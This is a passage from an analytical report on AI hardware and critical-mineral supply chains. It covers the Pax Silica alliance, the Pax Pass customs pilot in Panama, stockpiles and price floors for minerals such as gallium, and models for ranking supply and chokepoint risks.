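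China objects to the limit on rented computing and has threatened countermeasures. Its suspension of the mineral export ban ends on 27 January, three weeks before data centres serving Chinese customers must have their licences. If China retaliated by restricting mineral exports again, much of the harm would fall on manufacturers that have never sold or rented AI chips.

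## Allied agreements, trusted shipping and stockpiles

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that want to depend less on China for AI hardware and the minerals used to make it. Its members have signed two declarations, and the US State Department wants to test a system in Panama that would get vetted AI cargo through customs faster. Neither the declarations nor the customs system would replace a mineral that China stopped exporting. Governments have to rely on price guarantees, new refineries and stockpiles for that.

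### Who has joined

The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, but Asia Times reports that both attended the launch without signing. They joined later.

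Ten more signatories, including Germany, Chile, Panama and the European Union, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 by August. Paraguay became the 26th in October, and the list in ABC Color's *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para “superinteligencia* (2026) suggests Italy was the 25th.

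Several of the places that matter most to these supply chains are not on that list. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate statement with the United States but hasn't signed it. Mexico, which assembles a large share of America's AI servers, hasn't signed either, nor have Malaysia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Canada is also absent, and France takes part only through the EU.

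### What members have promised

The declaration creates no legal obligations. Its full text, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), contains no deadlines, spending targets or penalties, and no promise to share supplies in a shortage. Members "encourage" joint projects, "seek" ways to secure supply chains and "intend" to cooperate more closely. The most specific passages cover cooperation on enforcing each member's own rules on sensitive technology, and an effort to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

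That effort has limits. Singapore, a founding member, signed the group's second declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later, the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Singapore.

Ten governments signed that second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today reprinted in full. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow within days.

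The San Francisco Declaration defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that its signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include materials, components and the means of making them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport networks and the software that manages them. Shared definitions could eventually help governments screen the same investments or guard the same kinds of port, but the declaration doesn't require either.

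It also calls for working groups. The five proposed groups would cover:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The official names refer to "super intelligence" because President Trump signed an order renaming artificial intelligence, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency WAM, reports that officials discussed what the groups could deliver in six months, so the first results might appear around May 2027.

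### How Pax Pass would work

Pax Pass is the U.S. Department of State's name for a system that would attach checked records to a shipment of chips, AI servers or critical minerals. The department's call for bids, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), also calls it the Silicon Highway.

The process would start with documents that shippers and carriers already have to file, such as import security filings, air cargo screening data and ship manifests. A shipper could add commercial invoices. AI software would compare these records for contradictions and give the shipment a risk score. A shipment would presumably get a higher risk score if its invoice listed servers but its manifest listed cable.

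For the second, physical check, someone would X-ray and photograph the cargo, and the software would look for the wrong goods, the wrong quantity or an unexpected density. Shippers whose goods passed could go on a register of trusted parties. Customs officers in participating countries would then give these shippers' cargo "Fast Lane" processing but keep their legal power to stop it.

Finally, the system would log the cargo's journey from the first freight facility to the destination port. Each company that handled the cargo would sign its entry with a secret digital key. An entry altered later would no longer match its signature.

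A signed log can't prove that the original entry was true. Photographs might have exposed the smugglers who allegedly described Nvidia chips as generic computer parts, but would have done little against Greg Lui's alleged scheme, in which real servers went to the declared country and only later to China. The log would have ended at the port, before that diversion began. The State Department also wants to track where the equipment is finally used, but that would require information from data centres.

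X-rays have limits with minerals too. Some scanners estimate a material's atomic number, but gallium's (31) is close to zinc's (30). Zinc was one of the false labels on the gallium that Levi Parker described buying from China.

### Fifty million dollars for two phases

Phase 1 would cover Panama. After a successful pilot, the State Department would choose other countries to add to the system in Phase 2. The U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026) confirms that the $50 million covers both phases. The call for bids lists 21 eligible economies, including Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea. An even split would give each about $2.4 million.

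The department expects to make up to three awards and wants the work finished in 24 months, after which any further work would need funding from outside the US government. Panama's government plans to spend $105 million of its own over four years on related training, infrastructure and investment promotion, according to Metro Libre's *Pax Silica prioriza el suministro de tecnología*.

Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, announced in June that the United States was committing the $50 million, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). By August, the State Department said only that it "seeks to commit up to" that sum, working with Congress, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*.

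Applications closed on 20 August, and the project was due to start around the end of September. Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had received an award by 17 November. It also reports that the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, which may be a clerical error. No vetted cargo is known to have used the fast lane.

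### Whether the right cargo passes through Panama

The Panama Canal carries about 5% of world trade, according to Global Times, and Panama's ports handle around 10 million standard containers a year, according to a company announcement in CIO Influence. Neither figure shows how much of that traffic is AI hardware or critical minerals.

Judging by the main trade routes, very little of the cargo moving through Panama is probably AI hardware. Filled racks fly directly from Taiwan to the United States, and servers assembled in Mexico cross the border by truck. Refined gallium and germanium can also be flown. Congo's copper and cobalt leave from the Indian Ocean coast or from Angola, so shipments to Asia or Europe don't need to pass through Panama.

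Chilean copper is a better candidate. The United States normally imports more than half a million tonnes of it a year, much of it for buyers in the east. If all of that copper passed through Panama in containers, it would fill about 20,000 of them, or 0.2% of the ports' annual traffic. Cooling units, transformers and empty cabinets may also pass through Panama from Asia to data centres in the southern and eastern states.

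These cargoes gain the least from faster clearance, because a day's delay costs far less for a container of copper than for a filled server rack. Cargo that stays on board through the canal doesn't clear Panamanian customs, and a vetted container still has to wait for its ship to pass through. Pax Pass could therefore save time only for goods unloaded in Panama, or at a later port whose customs service accepts the checks.

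Panama makes more sense as a place to test the software. Its ports and customs service are small enough to work with closely, and mistakes there would delay few AI servers. The larger benefit would have to come from Phase 2, if Taiwan or Singapore adopted the system at their airports.

### When the operator also ships goods

If a company that runs Pax Pass also owned a shipping or warehouse business, it would be scoring its own cargo and its competitors'. It could give its own shipments better scores, or use rivals' invoices to learn who their customers are and what they pay.

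When a prospective applicant asked about this, the U.S. Department of State answered that applicants must disclose such interests, including those of their parent companies and commercial partners, and that the terms of each award would set out any safeguards. Those terms are not public, so nobody outside the department can tell whether they would require an independent audit or separate the scoring staff from the shipping business.

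Panama already has a similar commercial system. BigBear.ai, an American software company, developed it with Panama's Narval group, and the first user is Panama Transshipment Group, the country's largest logistics operator, according to Biometric Update's *BigBear.ai deploys biometric cargo security system in Panama*. Bureaucracy Times found no evidence that any of these companies had applied for the State Department's money. But the department wants Pax Pass to connect to software that shippers and ports already use, so logistics companies are likely to be involved.

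Customs officers could detect crude favouritism by comparing how often the software flags each company's shipments. If it flagged 10 of the operator's 1,000 shipments and 30 of a rival's 1,000, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. But the operator's cargo might be safer, so officers would also have to open some shipments at random. Companies also need a way to challenge poor scores, but Bureaucracy Times found no complete public rules for human review or appeals.

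### Which tools suit which disruption

The tools in this table address shortages that faster customs checks can't fix, such as when a factory's supplier has no export licence, but most of the tools take years.

| Tool | Disruption it suits | Size | When it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 joint response | Sudden export restriction | A promise to coordinate | At once, if members already hold stocks |
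| Quad investment | Lasting dependence on one country | Up to $20 billion | After new mines and plants open |
| Price floor | Cheap imports that bankrupt new producers | $110 per kg in the main US example | At once for a working mine |
| Purchase agreement | Lack of customers for a new plant | All the magnets from one US plant for ten years | From about 2028 |
| New refinery | Export ban that lasts years | 100 tonnes of gallium a year in one project | One to four years after the decision |
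| Stockpile | Licence delay or short ban | Usually 60–180 days of use | Days to weeks |

The G7 countries promised in June 2026 to coordinate their response if someone restricts their access to critical minerals, according to Law360's *G7 Leaders Pledge To Secure Critical Mineral Supply Chains*. Oil has had a much stronger arrangement since the 1970s. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and can release them together. No similar duty exists for gallium or rare earths, so a joint response might consist mainly of diplomatic pressure and countermeasures.

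The Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) wants to raise up to $20 billion in public and private money for mineral projects and recycling, according to Business Standard. Private investors will want some assurance about prices before they build anything.

### Price floors and purchase agreements

A new refinery outside China can fail even if customers want a second supplier, because Chinese producers can sell for less. A price floor protects the refinery from that. If the floor is F dollars per kilogram, the market price is P and the refinery sells Q kilograms, the government pays:

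payment = Q × (F − P), or nothing if P is above F

In July 2025, the US Defense Department guaranteed the mining company MP Materials $110 per kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth material in magnets. At the market price then, about $60, the government would owe $50 million on every 1,000 tonnes. The department also bought $400 million of MP's shares and promised that all the magnets from its planned factory would find buyers for ten years. MP expected to begin commissioning the factory in 2028.

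A government can instead set a price floor at the border, as the United States did for polysilicon. Importers then pay the higher price and pass some of the cost on to manufacturers. In February 2026, at a meeting attended by more than 50 countries, Vice President JD Vance proposed a critical minerals trading bloc whose members would use adjustable tariffs to defend minimum prices.

If a border price floor covers only the raw material, an importer can avoid it by buying a finished fan motor that contains cheap Chinese magnets, while an American motor maker pays the higher price for its rare earths. To close this gap, governments would have to extend the floor to magnets and then to products that contain them, which would be difficult to enforce.

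Either kind of floor helps if the new plant is still in business when China next restricts exports, but neither helps a factory that runs out of magnets next month.

### How long a new refinery takes

Japan has the longest experience with this approach. After China cut rare-earth exports in 2010, a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner that was building a refinery in Malaysia. The refinery began supplying customers in 2013. Over the following decade, Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60%, but it still bought nearly all its heavy rare earths from China. That left it exposed when Chinese shipments to Japan of yttrium, a heavy rare earth, fell in 2026.

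New gallium supply could come sooner because a plant can extract the metal at an existing alumina refinery. Alcoa, Sojitz and the governments of Australia, Japan and the United States are backing such a plant in Western Australia. In October 2025, they planned to start production by the end of 2026 and produce up to 100 tonnes a year. That would be about 11% of world production and five times US consumption.

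Korea Zinc's planned smelter in Tennessee would produce several metals, including gallium, germanium and antimony. The company announced the $7.4 billion project in December 2025 and expected the smelter to start operating in stages from 2029. Zinc and copper would provide much of the revenue, so the smelter wouldn't depend only on the small, volatile markets for minor metals.

### What governments keep in stock

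Of these tools, only stockpiles can supply a factory within weeks, provided the government has already filled them and the rules allow a release. This table is based on government plans announced between 2020 and early 2026.

| Stockpile | Size | Minerals | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Defense Stockpile | $2 billion of new money in 2025 | Dozens, including antimony, cobalt and germanium | For national defence only |
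| US Project Vault | About $12 billion planned | Those that member companies need | Members draw on their share and replace it, with full access in a major disruption |
| Japan | 60 days of use, up to 180 for riskier minerals | More than 30 rare metals | Government decision during a shortage |
| South Korea | Target of 100 days | About 20 rare metals | Within 8 days in an emergency |
| European Union | Pilot planned for 2026 | To be chosen | To be decided |

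The rules for releasing a stockpile can matter as much as its size. US law forbids using the National Defense Stockpile for economic purposes, so it normally couldn't supply a carmaker that has run out of magnets. Project Vault is meant to fill that gap. President Trump announced it in February 2026, with a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, and the rest of the funding from private sources.

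#### Gallium in days of cover

The number of days that a stock lasts is:

C = S / (d × g)

- C is the days of cover.
- S is the usable stock.
- d is normal daily use.
- g is the share of normal supply that has stopped.

American users hold 3,400 kg of gallium, which would last about 65 days at 52 kg a day if all supply stopped. A government stockpile covering another 180 days of use, Japan's upper level, would require about 9,400 kg and cost $5.4 million at 2025 prices. Together the two stocks would last 245 days, or 490 days if half of normal supply kept arriving.

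A slow release would waste much of a stockpile's protection. If the government took 60 days to deliver, a company with only 30 days of its own stock would have to stop production for 30 days, even though the country had enough gallium for eight months. South Korea's plan aimed to cut the release time from 60 days to 8, which would keep that company running.

A stockpile to cover a three-year wait for a new refinery would need 57,000 kg of gallium, worth about $33 million. The cost is low, but the metal would be hard to obtain because producers outside China make only about 9,000 kg of primary gallium a year. They would need more than six years to supply the stockpile.

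The practical time to buy gallium is while China's ban on exporting it to the United States is suspended, which for now means before 27 January 2027. During the suspension, China still forbids exports to American military users, which could block purchases for the National Defense Stockpile because the Defense Department runs it. Project Vault has a better chance of getting Chinese licences because its members are companies, although they would have to name the end user.

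#### Where stockpiling works badly

Copper is too bulky and widely used to stockpile cheaply. The United States uses roughly 1.7 million tonnes of refined copper a year, so 60 days of supply would cost about $3.4 billion at the end-of-November price. Copper also comes from many countries, which makes a complete loss of supply unlikely.

Magnets are hard to stockpile because each buyer needs its own shapes and grades. A government can store rare-earth oxide instead, but nearly all the factories that turn it into magnets are in China. Liquid helium doesn't keep for long in containers, so a long-term reserve needs underground storage.

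No government has a public stockpile of AI chips on a useful scale. A reserve equal to 60 days of US server imports from Taiwan and Mexico would cost around $38 billion, three times the planned size of Project Vault. It would also keep scarce chips idle, and they might be outdated by the time a crisis came.

### China's objection to Pax Silica

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls Pax Pass a "digital passport" and accuses the United States of extending its technology blockade to international shipping. It also argues that Pax Silica can't rearrange an industry that took decades to develop, and that American companies will lose customers and ideas if they try.

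When the U.S. State Department launched Pax Silica, it called the group "a positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. Its call for bids is blunter, presenting the project as an alternative to supply chains tied to "strategic competitors" and describing a long-term effort to outcompete them.

China is therefore right that the project is partly aimed at it. But the published plans would speed up approved cargo and wouldn't bar Chinese cargo from the canal. Chinese shippers would be worse off mainly if customs moved staff from the ordinary queue to the fast lane. The newspaper's point about self-sufficiency is stronger, because China still dominates rare-earth refining and gallium production.

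### Money, water and competing interests

The State Department announced in March 2026 that it planned to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full $250 million would pay for about 3% of Korea Zinc's smelter. When Paraguay joined the Pax Silica declaration, officials announced no projects, deadlines or investment, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos incorporó a Paraguay a la declaración Pax Silica* (2026).

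ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that the United States must offer its partners money and firm commitments to get them to build mines and plants. The State Department describes its fund as seed money for attracting private and allied investors. Seed money can work for software pilots, but the deals with MP Materials and Korea Zinc suggest that large refineries have needed much more public support.

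In the Philippines, more than 70 organisations have joined a campaign against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Maxwell reports that the site would cover about 3,000 football fields and that tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents say it would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the hub would use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for about 600,000 people at 150 litres each.

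Helberg has presented the hub as the first in a network across member countries. If the protests delay it, investors in the next hub will probably want more local consent or more public money before they commit.

Members also want different things from the group. The call for bids promises deals for American companies and thousands of American jobs, and only US organisations could apply. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a way to create business for European companies and strengthen the EU's technological sovereignty. Both sides can gain from a new refinery, but each would prefer to have it built at home.

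Stockpiling creates a more immediate conflict. If the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU all tried to buy non-Chinese gallium at once, they would bid against one another for the same 9,000 kg a year until the Australian plant or another new source started production. Pax Silica's declarations contain no rule for dividing that supply.

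## How analysts rank supply risks

Governments and companies can't stockpile every mineral or protect every route, so they rank the risks to decide which to deal with first. The simplest rankings only measure how few suppliers there are. Others estimate how likely a disruption is and what it would cost. Gallium is near the top of most rankings, but the positions of cobalt, tellurium and the Taiwan Strait vary.

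### The concentration index

The usual measure of dependence on a few suppliers is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared supplier shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one supplier's share of output, as a fraction. H is 1 if there is a single supplier and close to 0 if there are many small ones.

China produces 99% of primary gallium, so H is 0.99² = 0.98, and the remaining 1% adds almost nothing. For mined antimony, the shares of China, Russia and Tajikistan give 0.36² + 0.29² + 0.20² = 0.25. The other 15% of output would add only 0.02 even if it all came from one country. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated, which is about one for gallium and almost four for antimony.

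The concentration index, H, can vary with the stage of production. Antimony mining looks fairly diverse, but most of America's imported antimony oxide used to come from China. The index also can't detect a shortage caused by rising demand. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so its H could be as low as 0.33, whereas China's share alone contributes 0.58 to the H for refined cobalt. Yet AI chipmakers are short of memory, and cobalt prices were falling before Congo's latest ban.

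The IEA's *Outlook for key minerals* uses an "N-1" test, which measures the supply that remains when the largest supplier is removed. China's share of rare-earth refining was 85% in 2025, and the IEA projects that it will fall to 70% by 2035. China's contribution to H would fall by about a third, from 0.72 to 0.49. Other countries' share of supply would double from 15% to 30%, which would matter more to a magnet maker preparing for a Chinese export ban.

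### The expected-loss rule

A concentrated supply does no harm until something interrupts it. A simple estimate of the yearly harm is:

expected loss = p × (T − C) × L, or zero if T is less than C

As before, T is the length of the interruption in days and C is the buyer's days of cover. The new terms are p, the chance of the interruption in a year (or the number of interruptions expected per year), and L, the loss per day without supply.

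Suppose a factory holds enough stock for 60 days. Its port has ten five-day delays a year, far enough apart for the factory to restock after each one, so the delays cause no lost production. The factory also faces a 10% yearly chance of a 180-day export ban. A ban would stop production for 180 − 60 = 120 days, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 120 = 12 days a year. If each lost day costs $150,000, that is $1.8 million a year.

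An analyst using the factory's delivery records would probably rank the port above the ban, because the port causes 50 days of delay every year, while most years have no ban. A common type of risk matrix doesn't help much either. Analysts score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, so the port delays (5 × 1) and the ban (1 × 5) get the same score.

The average of 12 days can also be misleading, because the factory would lose nothing in nine years out of ten and four months of production in the other. A company that couldn't survive a four-month shutdown should plan for one.

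The result for the ban changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Expected lost days a year |
|---|---|
| Original case | 12 |
| Substitutes and other suppliers cover half of normal use | 3 |
| A second supplier could meet all demand, and its risk is independent | about 1 |
| The same event would stop both suppliers | 12 |
| Panic buying leaves the factory with 30 days of cover when the ban starts | 15 |

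With half of normal use covered, the factory needs only 90 days' worth of material from stock during the ban. It has 60, so it loses the equivalent of 30 days' production. If two independent suppliers each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year is 1%. But two suppliers that ship through the same strait, or need licences from the same ministry, may offer little more protection than one.

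### The Geological Survey's model

*Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) estimates expected losses for the whole American economy. Its model for the US Geological Survey covers 84 minerals and mineral products and more than 1,200 scenarios. In each scenario, one country cuts off America's supply of one mineral for a year and prevents other countries from passing it on to the US.

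The model first works out what share of the available supply would disappear:

n = NI / (R + NI)

NI is America's net imports from the restricting country, and R is production in the rest of the world. Spare capacity elsewhere and higher prices then make up part of the shortfall. If Russia cut off palladium, for example, the price would rise 24% and the available supply would fall about 5%. The model spreads the shortage over 402 industries, assuming they would keep their activity as close to normal as possible. It estimates that the cut-off would reduce GDP by about $1 billion. At a 4.1% yearly probability, the expected loss is about $40 million a year.

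The researchers set the probability at 100% for 17 minerals that China had already restricted. For nearly all the other scenarios they used machine-learning estimates based largely on past trade barriers. This table shows some of the results, in millions of dollars a year:

| Mineral | Rank | Expected loss | From lower output | From higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarium | 1 | 4,498 | 2,003 | 2,266 |
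| Rhodium | 2 | 2,752 | 727 | 2,151 |
| Gallium | 6 | 1,419 | 1,231 | 116 |
| Germanium | 7 | 814 | 744 | 29 |
| Antimony | 19 | 131 | 32 | 99 |
| Refined copper | 29 | 56 | 4 | 114 |
| Helium | 81 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns cover only the industries that buy the mineral. The totals also include effects on other industries and gains for American producers, which is why copper's total is lower than its price effect.

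A gallium cut-off would mostly reduce factory output, whereas losing copper supplies would mostly raise factories' costs. Antimony is more like copper in this respect, which fits what happened after China's ban, when American buyers paid far more but still found supplies.

The ranking depends heavily on the probabilities. A South African rhodium cut-off would cost $64 billion, but it has only a 4% chance in the model. If a gallium cut-off had the same chance, its expected loss would be $57 million, about the same as copper's.

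A probability of 100% also overstates what China did, because some of the restricted minerals still reached American buyers, as Nassar and colleagues acknowledge for antimony. The $1.4 billion estimate for gallium is therefore better read as the cost of a complete cut-off than as a forecast.

Samarium is used in magnets for missiles and navigation equipment, and almost all of it comes from China. Its first place is also uncertain because demand responds so little to price that the researchers had to cap the price at roughly the level that would eliminate buyers' entire value added.

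The model also leaves out speculative price spikes, restrictions longer than a year, and cut-offs of several minerals at once. The last omission matters because China restricted seven rare earths together in April 2025.

The IEA estimates that China's wider controls on rare earths, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is far more than the expected losses in the Geological Survey's model, which total about $11 billion for the six rare earths with a 100% probability. The IEA's figure covers many more countries and measures the full value of goods that depend on rare earths, so it includes the whole value of a car even if the carmaker could find another magnet.

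### Modelling straits and canals

Verschuur, Lumma and Hall (2025), in *Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints*, applied a similar approach to 24 straits and canals. They considered eight hazards, including cyclones, piracy and war, and calculated the trade that each would disrupt:

trade disrupted = p × (V / 365) × S × D

Analysts can estimate the expected yearly disruption to trade through a passage by multiplying the yearly value of that trade by the share that stops, the fraction of the year the stoppage lasts, and the yearly chance of the event. A drought like the one at the Panama Canal in 2023–24 has an estimated yearly chance of 1 in 40. It would stop a third of the trade for 250 days, so the expected disruption is about 0.6% of the canal's yearly trade, or $4.3 billion.

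Across all 24 passages, the expected disruption is $192 billion a year, or 0.8% of world trade. Most of that cargo would still arrive, so the expected economic loss is much smaller, at $10.7 billion. Higher container rates add another $3.4 billion, although the paper's discussion section gives $7.6 billion.

| Passage | Trade disrupted per year | Economic loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bab el-Mandeb (southern Red Sea) | $58.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
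| Suez Canal | $44.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Taiwan Strait | $37.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Malacca Strait | $12.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Strait of Hormuz | $1.9 billion | $0.4 billion |

Each dollar of disrupted trade costs about 2 cents at the Taiwan Strait, where ships can take a short detour, and about 21 cents at Hormuz, where they have no detour. The Taiwan figure covers only ships using the strait, not the loss of Taiwan's chips.

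Verschuur and colleagues count lost production only when a delay outlasts a company's inventory, as in the expected-loss rule. But they assume the company then loses only the value of the missing imports. By that method, a year without gallium imports would cost the United States about $15 million, roughly a hundredth of the Geological Survey's estimate. The method therefore greatly understates the harm from losing a cheap but essential input.

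They also treat disruptions as independent in their main estimates, then test that assumption. Of the simulated cyclones that closed a passage, 40% closed more than one. The original data on how much each country depends on each passage contained an error, so anyone using the country-level results should check that they have the corrected data, which are in *Maritime chokepoint dependencies and systemic risks* (2025).

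#### What ships do after a closure

Devetak, Verschuur and Klimek (2026), in *Adaptive rerouting reshapes impacts of maritime chokepoint disruptions*, simulated how 35,954 ships reroute when a passage closes. They compared the results with a count of the voyages that normally use each passage. The count overstated the losses from closing Malacca, because ships have an easy detour. It understated the losses from closing Suez and Panama, because a ship that arrives late at one port is also late at the next.

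Each extra day of a Suez closure reduces world ship arrivals by about 3% of a normal day's total. The loss from closing Suez, Panama and Malacca together is 7.7%, close to the sum of the three separate losses. For Hormuz, however, doubling a closure from 28 to 56 days more than triples the loss, from 0.74 to 2.54 days of world arrivals.

Knowing when a passage will reopen helps more than knowing when it will close. In a 50-day closure of Suez, Panama and Malacca, ships lose 4.62 days of arrivals if they know neither date, 4.43 if they know only the start, and 3.78 if they know only the end. A captain who knows the reopening date can decide whether to wait or take the detour. During the 2026 Hormuz closure, nobody could give captains a reliable reopening date.

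The model reproduced the effects of the 2021 Suez blockage reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.65 between simulated and actual changes at ports. But it counts ships without weighting them by the value of their cargo, so a shipload of sulphur that keeps a nickel plant running counts the same as a shipload of sand.

### Mapping the chip industry

Trade statistics show which countries trade chips but rarely which company depends on which supplier. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) uses AI to map the links between semiconductor companies over time. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) describes a tool for a European industry alliance. The tool extracts risks and opportunities from company documents, which an algorithm, a language model and human experts then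 score. The tool will miss any dependency that companies don't know about or prefer not to publish.

A map can also show who could retaliate. According to *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), two countries can have substantial power over each other through different supply chains. The United States and China are one example, as their chip and mineral controls show.

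### When a government causes the disruption

Past frequency is a poor guide to what governments will do, though it is a fair guide to cyclones. The Geological Survey's model estimates an 11% yearly chance that Canada will cut off potash, a fertiliser mineral, but only a 4% chance that Russia will cut off palladium. One reason is that Canada restricted mineral exports in eight of the years from 1989 to 2023, and Russia in six. The researchers concede that the Russian figure might seem low given recent tensions.

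The shipping study has the same weakness. Its data on conflicts between states end in 2014, so they could not reflect how relations with Iran had changed since then. The study gave Hormuz a fairly low score only months before the 2026 war. One war doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, since unlikely events do happen.

An export ban puts more pressure on a country with 30 days of stock than on one with a year's supply, so a stockpile may reduce the chance of a ban as well as the damage from one. In the expected-loss rule, the probability p would then depend on the damage C. A government can also extend a ban until the stock runs out, whereas the length of a storm doesn't depend on the stockpile.

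When the probability of a cut-off is unknown, analysts can calculate how high it would have to be to justify protection. Interest on a stockpile holding a year's supply of gallium for all American users would be about $880,000 a year. If a year-long cut-off would cost $1.4 billion, the stockpile would pay for itself at any yearly probability above about 1 in 1,600. Even if the modelled loss is ten times too high, the threshold is only about 1 in 160.

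Interest on a 60-day national stockpile of copper would be about $270 million a year. The model estimates that a year-long Chilean cut-off would cause a loss of $878 million. The stockpile would therefore be worth the interest only if the yearly probability of a cut-off were at least 31%, but the model estimates it at 4%. This makes the case for stockpiling copper weak, unlike the case for gallium, which is strong under almost any assumption.

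### Where the rankings differ

The IEA scores minerals on how concentrated their supply is, whether buyers have alternatives, and how important the minerals are to industries such as defence and semiconductors. Gallium, germanium, magnet rare earths, yttrium, graphite, tungsten, tellurium and cobalt score among the highest.

| Mineral | Concentration index | Geological Survey rank, out of 84 | Among the IEA's highest scores |
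|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 0.98 | 6 | Yes |
| Cobalt | At least 0.58 (refining) | 34 (chemicals), 65 (metal) | Yes |
| Antimony | 0.25–0.28 (mining) | 19 | No |
| Copper | At least 0.22 (refining) | 29 (refined) | No |
| Tellurium | – | 76 | Yes |

Gallium ranks high on all three methods. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend on the fact that China makes nearly all of the world's gallium.

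Tellurium ranks low in the American model because a copper operation in Utah began recovering it, which turned the United States from a heavy importer into a net exporter. But the Utah material still needs refining abroad, so the low rank may understate the supply risk.

Cobalt's rank depends on which form analysts assess. The American model covers cobalt chemicals and cobalt metal, and nearly all the expected loss for chemicals comes from the possibility that China cuts off supply. Congo, despite its two export bans, barely affects the result because other countries refine its cobalt.

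Helium ranks 81st because American producers would gain about as much from higher prices as American buyers would lose. The same model applied to Taiwan would almost certainly rank helium much higher, because Taiwan's chipmakers relied heavily on Qatari helium.
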